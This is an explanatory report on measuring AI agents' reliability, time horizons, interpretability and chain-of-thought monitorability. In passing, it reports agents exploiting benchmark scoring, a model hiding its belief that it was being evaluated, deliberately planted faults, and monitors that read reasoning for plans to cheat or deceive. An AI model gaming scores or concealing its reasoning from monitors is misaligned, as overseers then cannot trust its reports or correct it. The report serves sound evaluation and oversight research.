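Safety engineers set failure-rate targets far below what these tests could detect. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The strictest, SIL 4, requires a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, to fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, but that is the lower end of the band.

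| Target | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
| SIL 4: fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Aviation: fewer than 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A thousand aircraft flying non-stop would need over 340 years to complete 3 billion hours, so aircraft makers cannot rely on test flights to measure very rare failures. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This method is hard to apply to language models. Two copies of one model that receive the same confusing request will probably make the same mistake, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied.

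The units also differ, so a failure rate per request has to be converted to an hourly rate before it can be compared with aviation's. If an agent handles ten requests an hour and 1 in 10,000 ends in catastrophic failure, it fails catastrophically once every 1,000 hours on average, which is a million times the aviation rate. Most AI products do not need to meet the aviation target, because most of their failures are not fatal. Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it works without review.

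### Scoring how bad a failure is

Rabanser and colleagues score severity with the two safety metrics among their twelve. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of a list of rules. For each task with a violation, a language model acting as judge rates the worst one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). The harm score is 1 minus the average of these ratings. The combined safety score is:

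safety = 1 − (violation rate × average severity of violations)

This score is 1 minus risk, classically defined as probability times expected harm. Suppose one agent commits minor violations on 4% of tasks and another commits severe violations on 1%. Both score 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. They are equally safe only if a severe violation is four times as bad as a minor one, as the weights assume. In the refund example, the severe failure cost 10,000 times as much as the minor one.

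The harm score can also fall when an agent improves. An agent with nine minor violations and one severe one scores 0.675, but if its developer eliminates the nine minor ones, the score drops to 0. The harm score therefore makes sense only alongside compliance.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that does catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on consistency, robustness and predictability, including safety with equal weight would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

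The checks on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, covered whether the agent blocked unauthorised changes, charged the right amounts, verified identities and resisted attempts to get round the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. These results are encouraging, but 26 tasks are too few to establish a severe-violation rate anywhere near 1 in 10,000. Errors by the judge also limit precision. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs, false alarms would outnumber real violations by about 100 to 1.

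### Time horizons

An average success rate also does not show how performance changes with the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the non-profit evaluator METR, reports the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

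METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p equals 0.8.

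METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

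Figures at 80% are scarcer for new models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol includes none. For GPT-5, from August 2025, METR published figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

Estimates of strong models' horizons are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved most of the tasks and few were long enough to test its limits. METR's enlarged suite (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. It warned that this suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and has since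 added longer tasks.

Errors in human completion times affect models' time horizons much more than the trend in those horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Some apparent successes are also false. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had exploited the scoring.

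METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style figures from other benchmark scores, so conversion error may explain part of the gap, though it would have to be enormous to explain all of it. Buyers should not expect a horizon measured on tidy software tasks to hold for messy office work.

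### What a constant failure rate would imply

A buyer usually needs more than 50% success. The simplest way to convert a 50% horizon to a stricter one is to assume that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. The chance of finishing then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

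p = 2^(−t/h)

Rearranging gives the task length for a given success rate, t = h × log₂(1/p). With a 10-hour horizon, a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 10 × log₂(1.25), or 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 10 × log₂(1/0.99) hours, or about 9 minutes.

GPT-5's published values do not fit this model well. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 44 minutes, compared with METR's 25. Its chance of success falls more gradually with length than the model predicts, so it fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones. The last column below uses METR's type of curve with the slope implied by GPT-5's two values:

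| Success required | Constant failure rate | METR-type curve, GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

The two methods differ by less than a factor of two at 80% but by a factor of four at 99%.

Results on individual tasks fit the constant-rate model even less well. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would succeed on about half its attempts at each task near its horizon. With six attempts per task, it would then get the same result every time on only about 3% of tasks. Most of its failures therefore depend on which task it gets rather than on chance errors during an attempt.

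Each task could still have a constant failure rate if some tasks have higher rates than others. Averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the more gradual decline seen in GPT-5. But the rate for one task would then be a poor guide to the rate for another of the same length.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical model, which allows for difficulty staying nearly flat over this range, predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve. Both 99% figures in the table fall in or at the edge of this range, where task length is a weak guide to success.

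METR does not publish 99% horizons because, it says, they would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to broken ones. If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. The constant-rate model is reasonable for a rough conversion from a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon. A buyer who needs 99% reliability on a particular job should test that job, which takes about 300 runs without a failure.

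### Two attempts at pass marks

Buyers also need to know what score is good enough. MLCommons has tried two approaches. The first, AILuminate, launched in December 2024 and grades chat systems on their responses to prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. The grade depends on how often a system's responses break the benchmark's rules, compared with a reference system built from open-weight models. A system is rated Poor if its rate is more than three times the reference rate, Good if it is between half and one and a half times, and Very Good if it is below half.

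These grades are relative to a reference system, except for the top grade, Excellent, which has a fixed limit of 0.1%. If the reference system broke the rules on 4% of prompts, a system that broke them on 3% would be graded Good. The official test has about 12,000 hidden prompts, enough to check the 0.1% limit overall. But if the prompts are evenly divided, each hazard gets only about 1,000, and finding no violations in 1,000 prompts shows only that the rate is below 0.3%.

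The second is for agents. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, propose that a product should climb through a series of levels, separately for each task:

| Level | What the product has to show |
|---|---|
| R0, Research Grade | Early evidence that it may be able to do the task |
| R1, Capable | Correct results in usual circumstances |
| R2, Bounded | It stays within its intended task |
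| R3, Confidential, Controlled and Robust | It protects private data, asks for consent, and handles unusual cases, errors and ambiguity |
| R4, Secure | It resists attacks and misuse |
| R5, Reliable | It is predictable, explains its actions and ignores irrelevant details |

Each level has one or more principles, with examples of passing and failing behaviour. In the example for "Handle Uncertainty Robustly", a customer in Indiana asks for a flight to Portland. A good agent asks whether they mean Maine or Oregon, and a bad one books a flight to Oregon. MLCommons plans to build the expensive tests for a level only once products seem ready for that level, because testing thousands of tasks at every level would cost too much.

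The ladder requires products to meet reliability thresholds, but version 0.1 doesn't specify their values and gives only illustrative statements, such as that customers make bookings successfully 99.9% of the time. When MLCommons published this version in December 2025, no task had moved from R0 to R1. Agents did not succeed often enough on four consecutive attempts at airline booking, retail orders or phone support. Running a simulated vending machine was a possible exception that needed closer study.

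Neither a high nor a low score on a research benchmark proves whether an agent can do a task. McGregor and colleagues point out that an agent with a high score may have exploited a quirk of the test. They treat a low score as proof that the agent cannot do the task, but a capable agent can also fail on faulty tasks like those in the original τ-bench.

A pass at R1 would be more useful to a buyer than a leaderboard score because it would come from testing a finished product on a specific job, with test cases the developer had not seen. It would not show that the product keeps passengers' details private, which R3 covers, or that it withstands attackers, which R4 covers.

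The strength of the evidence would depend on the number of runs. Suppose 20 products that each fail on 0.2% of bookings, twice the rate a 99.9% standard allows, were tested and had to complete 1,000 bookings without a failure. Each would have a 13.5% chance of passing, so two or three probably would. Even a product that meets the standard could get 100 bookings wrong a day at an airline that takes 100,000, and the airline could not tell from the pass whether those passengers had the wrong seat or a ticket to the wrong city.

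## Measuring interpretability: simple models, tests with people and tests of explanations

A bank that wants an interpretable system for loan decisions could take any of three approaches. It could use a scorecard with five factors, which a clerk can work through on paper. It could use a neural network, whose output depends on millions or billions of parameters, and add a program that lists the factors behind each decision. Or it could use the same network and hire researchers to find out what its internal parts do.

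*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) calls the scorecard's quality "intrinsic interpretability" and the added program "post-hoc explanation". The scorecard's explanation is exact because it is the model itself. An explanation added afterwards is an approximation and may misdescribe how the network reached its decision. The researchers' work is mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

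Each has its own metrics, and the results can't be converted into one another because they measure different things. The scorecard's count of 5 coefficients measures the model itself. The added explanations might score 0.48 on a test of how well they describe the network, which measures the explanation method. The researchers might also have found a group of parts that reproduces 85% of the network's behaviour. That figure measures what they have learned, so it could rise next year without any change to the network.

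### Counting the parts of a simple model

Counts are the easiest metrics to standardise. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its size is the number of nonzero coefficients. A decision tree consists of a series of yes-or-no questions, and its size is the number of nodes, meaning questions plus possible outcomes.

Billa and colleagues used these counts as stand-ins for interpretability when they tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They compared the methods mainly on predictive performance. They did not use the counts to rank linear models against trees, because they hold that nobody can compare interpretability objectively across such different kinds of model.

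A large linear model and a small tree show the difficulty. Imagine a linear model with 40 non-zero coefficients and a tree with seven questions on three levels, which makes 15 nodes:

| What the reader wants to do | Linear model, 40 coefficients | Tree, 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Work out one decision by hand | 40 multiplications and a sum | Three questions |
| Find the effect of an extra $1,000 of income | Read one coefficient | Depends on the applicant: often nothing, sometimes a reversed decision |
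| List every factor the model can use | 40 factors | At most seven |

A clerk who has to reproduce decisions would choose the tree. An economist who wants to know how much income matters would probably choose the linear model, even though it has more parts. Similarly, Billa and colleagues list trees under simulatability (a person can work through the model) and linear models under decomposability (each part has its own meaning). They also include a method that predicts from the most similar past cases and has no coefficients or nodes to count.

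The count works better within one family of models. A linear model with 5 coefficients is easier to use than one with 40 for every purpose in the table, provided that the inputs are equally easy to understand. If a developer combined ten factors into a single "financial health index", the model would have one coefficient in place of ten, but the applicant would understand less.

Small counts also cost something. Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly search for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

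*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that could apply to any kind of model. It measures how far a model violates three requirements, set with a particular user in mind. The model must use concepts such as "small" or "round" as that user does, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them in a way the user can follow. The paper reports language models that meet these requirements and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design.

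This approach is the most promising way to put different kinds of model on a common scale, but the scores depend on the chosen user. The same model would score differently for a clinician than for a patient. A standard based on this approach would first have to specify a reference user, and no existing count or formula can be used to choose one.

### Tests with people

An alternative is to give people the model and measure what they can do with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that interpretability can't be observed directly, and that designers should judge it by users' behaviour instead of by designers' intuition. One such behaviour is simulation. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output from its input.

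In one experiment, 1,250 people in the United States, recruited through an online work platform, estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model, which used either two factors (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and was either clear, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box. A fifth group had no model.

The four versions gave the same predictions on the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour there came from the presentation. After ten practice apartments, each participant saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

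- **Simulation error** is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it. If the model predicts $1.2 million and the participant guessed $1.0 million, the error is $200,000.
- **Deviation** is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate. On ordinary apartments a small deviation is good, because the model was more accurate than the participants.
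- **Error detection** is the deviation on apartments that the model gets badly wrong, where a large one is good.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The last two apartments exploited this fault. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median. In the table, p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the presentations had no effect:

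| Question | 1,250 people | 750 people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clear two-factor model make simulation easier? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Did people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than the eight-factor black box? | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |
| Did clear models help people correct the price of the three-bathroom apartment? | No, people corrected it less (p = 0.003) | No, people corrected it less (p < 0.001) |

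For the two-bathroom apartment, people shown the clear model and people shown the black-box version did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's predictions, but those with the clear model made worse price estimates. People with no model made the best estimates.

Two follow-up experiments suggest that people missed the errors because they had too much to read. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model's, those with clear models corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of clear models essentially disappeared. The eight-factor clear model, which put the most information on the screen, gave the worst results for simulation, deviation and price estimates in the first two experiments.

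A simulatability score would therefore rank the clear two-factor model first, while an error-detection score would favour the black boxes. An average of the two would be no use to a buyer who needs staff to catch mistakes. The follow-ups also show that one sentence on the screen can determine the result, so a protocol for such tests would have to specify what the screen shows as well as which model is used.

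The participants were laypeople, and the largest model had eight inputs. A trained auditor with a week to study a model might well benefit from seeing its coefficients. The researchers sized the first experiment to detect a $50,000 difference in deviation, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. But participants in both large samples were worse at detecting errors with the clearer model, which is enough to reject the assumption that a clearer model automatically helps people notice when it is wrong.

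### Deletion tests

No clerk can work through a large neural network, so its users depend on explanations added afterwards. Many of these give each input an importance score. A deletion test checks the scores by removing inputs and watching the output. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used two common versions on models that read hospital records. With made-up numbers, the procedure is as follows:

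1. The model reads a patient's record and gives a 0.90 probability of death.
2. The explanation method scores every item in the record, and the tester sorts the items into relevant and irrelevant ones.
3. The tester deletes the relevant items, and the probability falls to 0.40. The drop of 0.50 is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and higher is better.
4. The tester restores them and deletes the irrelevant items instead. The probability falls to 0.85. The drop of 0.05 is the explanation's sufficiency, and lower is better, because the items that remain should be enough to support the prediction.
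5. The combined score is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which is 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.48.

Fan and colleagues applied six explanation methods to three models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and a dangerous complication of diabetes. As a baseline, they highlighted items at random. One method, Chefer, works only on models with attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the input against one another, so they could apply it to only six of the nine pairs of model and task.

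| Method | Pairs in which it beat random highlighting | Pairs in which it beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and SHAP are among the best-known explanation methods. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single case, and SHAP averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others. Despite its popularity, LIME gave explanations worse than chance in a third of these settings. Computing time also matters. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 predictions in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP.

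The test can mislead because a model may react to the deletion instead of to the loss of information. The model learned from ordinary records, and a record with most of its entries missing is unlike any of them. The result also depends on how the tester deletes an item. If the tester replaces a heart rate with zero, the model may treat the zero as a very strong sign of death. The tester could retrain the model on records with the same items missing, but the result would describe a new model and not the one the hospital uses.

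Duplicate information causes the opposite error, in which a correct explanation gets a low score. Creatinine and urea both indicate how well the kidneys work. An explanation may correctly name creatinine as important, but if urea gives the model much the same information, deleting creatinine will barely change the output.

Deletion scores are also unreliable for comparing models. A probability of 0.99 can fall further than one of 0.60, so a more confident model can get higher scores for its explanations even if they are no better. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing methods separately for each pair of model and task.

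### Checks on randomised networks

Comparing an explanation with random highlighting tests whether it beats guesswork. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes another check, which tests whether the explanation depends on the network. The tester produces an explanation, replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, usually one layer at a time, and produces the explanation again. Replacing the parameters removes what the network learned about the task, so a method that describes what the network learned should now give a very different result.

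Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for highlighting parts of an image gave almost the same picture before and after the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. Such a method may do little more than trace the edges in the photograph. If the photograph shows a bird, people find the picture convincing because the highlighted lines form a bird, but almost the same lines would appear if the network had learned nothing.

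Failing this check is strong evidence against an explanation method, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour, because an explanation can change when the network changes and still be wrong about both versions. Like the deletion test, the check is a test of explanation methods and does not show which of two networks is easier to understand.

### Benchmarks for explanations of a network's internals

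Mechanistic interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. For years they had few common standards for comparing their methods. Two benchmarks from 2025 were designed to provide them.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks. One track tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that matter most for a task. Each method produces circuits of various sizes, and the benchmark measures how faithfully each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method that recovers most of the behaviour with a tenth of the connections scores higher than one that needs half of them.

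The other track is about causal variables, the intermediate facts a model represents as it works. Suppose researchers think that certain activations record which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. They can copy those activations from a run in which the answer was C into a run in which it was A. If they are right, the model will answer C in the second run. The score depends on how often the behaviour changes as predicted.

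In the circuit track, the best methods either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to switch off. In the other track, a supervised method called distributed alignment search did best, though it has the advantage that researchers specify which variable it should look for. The result for sparse autoencoders, then among the field's most popular tools, was more surprising.

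A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts the model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, known as a feature, will represent one recognisable concept. Mueller and colleagues found that these features were no better for locating causal variables than the model's individual neurons, which they were meant to improve on.

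*SAEBench* (2025) tests sparse autoencoders in more detail, with eight evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How accurately and how sparsely the autoencoder rebuilds the activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept |
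| Feature absorption | Whether a specific feature hides cases that a general one should cover |
| RAVEL | Whether changing one attribute, such as a city's country, leaves its other attributes alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's features affects that concept and no other |
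| Unlearning | Whether removing features removes a chosen area of knowledge |

Its main finding was that better scores on the usual proxy measures, such as reconstruction accuracy, did not reliably lead to better results in practical use. This is another example of the construct validity problem, within a single family of tools. The Matryoshka autoencoder, for instance, did slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts, so researchers who optimised only for the proxies would have rejected it.

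*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well, and methods that allowed for non-linear relationships made substantial gains on causal variables. *CE-Bench* (2025) added another benchmark for sparse autoencoders, based on contrasting texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared three "lenses" for reading concepts from a model's middle layers and found that their new one more reliably showed the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

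All of these rank interpretability tools rather than AI models. The leaderboard accepts circuit-finding methods, for example, so a company cannot use it to learn whether its chatbot is more interpretable than a competitor's.

### From ranking methods to ranking models

The benchmarks could easily compare models instead of methods, by fixing the method and varying the model, but the results would be ambiguous. If a circuit-finding method scores 0.8 on one model and 0.6 on another, the second model may be harder to interpret, or the method may suit the first one better. Agent benchmarks have the same problem with scaffolds, but there a tester can at least try several standard ones. Interpretability tools change so quickly that a model's score could double when a better tool is published.

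Recent research on neurons comes closer to measuring the model itself. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. They then tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict what the neurons would do. This resembles the test by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who gave people a set of coefficients. The second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Where neurons were strongly active, using its token-by-token predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

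The 95% figure comes from an easy test. Random passages hardly ever mention Colorado, so even a vague description of a neuron that responds to mentions of Colorado would pass. The 73% figure comes from a harder test, but one that leaves out weak activity. Tigges and colleagues argue that this omission is minor, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and would gain if neurons turned out to be readable.

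Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B helps produce the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs when judged by the texts that activate it but only one when judged by its output, so whether it counts as interpretable depends on which of these the researcher examines.

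One direct comparison between networks comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay also from Goodfire. It reports that when researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image model, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

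If that holds up, the share of interpretable neurons could become a metric for models, and developers could design models to raise it. But Cammarata attributes the early result partly to weak tools, so the original figure depended on the tools as well as the network. A fair comparison would need the same tools and judges for both networks, and the judges should not know which network a neuron came from. It would also have to extend beyond one layer of an image model.

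### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests using interpretation to evaluate whether a model works for the right reasons, rather than scoring how interpretable the model is, because two models can give identical answers while one relies on sound computation and the other on a shortcut.

Their example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish form. The model may use the masculine because of the profession, which would be a bias, or because masculine is the default. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form, in a model trained on texts where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. They can't tell from similar texts whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male", but they could find out by testing it on a text about a female doctor or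 a male nurse.

Lee and colleagues conclude that an interpretation must meet three conditions before it can count as evaluation. It must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that it holds across runs and for unfamiliar inputs. And it must be predictive, so that it forecasts failures nobody has seen yet. They grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
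|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which make decisions through concepts named by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, read as a map of what the model looked at | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all the conditions. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the training text. In one case, a feature for refusing harmful requests found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

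The grades are judgements, not measurements, and a single grade for a whole family can hide large differences between its methods. Attention fails every condition here, yet the most faithful method in Fan and colleagues' hospital tests was Chefer, which combines attention with a measure of how strongly attention affects the output. The low grade fits raw attention maps better than it fits methods built on them.

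The argument is still a good one, because interpretation could settle questions that ordinary tests can leave open. Lee and colleagues describe datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which models could often find the answer from one sentence alone. Later research showed that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use this shortcut, although the earlier result had seemed to prove that they did. Accuracy on the original test could not have shown whether a model was using it.

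### Do explanations have a right answer?

Testers can check a mathematics model's output against known answers, but it is less clear whether an explanation of a neural network has a known answer to check against. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* summarises a tool that translates activations into text. The company acknowledges there that it does not know what thoughts an activation encodes and so cannot directly check whether an explanation is accurate.

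*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a language model to explain activations in text. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A close match shows that the text carried the information needed to rebuild the activation, but not that a human reader would take the same information from it, since the two copies could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. The paper notes that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or interpretable, though they did become more informative as training went on.

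This doubt applies to some kinds of interpretability more than others. The correct explanation of a five-factor scorecard is the scorecard itself. For a neural network, experiments can establish what happens when somebody changes an activation, but they may not settle which of several descriptions is right. Lee and colleagues point out that several features can appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose the true cause.

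Researchers can get round this problem by training a model to misbehave in a known way and asking investigators who haven't been told the fault to find it. They can then check the investigators' answers against the known fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their tool outperformed the alternatives on a test of this kind, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is probably the soundest metric available for interpretability tools, because it measures something people want the tools for. Its weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

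### What Anthropic's tools can do so far

Anthropic now judges much of its interpretability research by practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

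A tool that translates activations into text helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. It also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these with other methods.

Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the written reasoning will miss whatever the model leaves out.

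These results come from a developer that examines its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat them on a closed model because they cannot see its activations. Two companies could each report that internal monitoring caught 90% of planted faults, but if they used different tools and faults, the figures would not show which model is easier to monitor. To compare the models, a regulator would need access to both, or a single set of planted faults that both companies agreed to use.

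## Measuring whether a model's written reasoning can be checked

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Reading it takes no special tools, so a developer can have a second model, called a monitor, check it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat. This works only if the text reveals what the reasoning model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, whether harmful, such as deceiving the user, or harmless, such as relying on a hint.

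Monitorability covers much less than interpretability, because a monitor only has to answer a specific question about what the model did. But it is one of the few interpretability-related scores that a developer reports for several of its frontier models. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) commit OpenAI to reporting monitorability in the system cards (safety reports) of future frontier reasoning models as long as the method remains important to the company's safety strategy. They also added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

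### Monitorability and faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Deletion tests try to establish the same property for importance scores. Guan and colleagues use long multiplication to explain how faithfulness differs from monitorability. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing that step down. Its chain of thought is then not fully faithful, because it omits a calculation the model used. A monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow the working, so the omission doesn't reduce monitorability.

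A chain of thought may contain every step, but in a form the monitor can't understand. Guan and colleagues call this a failure of legibility.

They prefer to measure monitorability because complete faithfulness is more than a safety check needs and may be impossible to measure. This argument is convincing when the monitor can fill in steps the model leaves out. It is less convincing when the monitor lacks much of the model's knowledge, because it may then be unable to fill in a step that the model can skip.

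A monitorability score depends on both the model and the monitor, much as an agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. OpenAI found that larger and more capable monitors were generally better at monitoring the same model. A company could therefore raise its model's score by switching to a better monitor, so scores from different monitors are not comparable.

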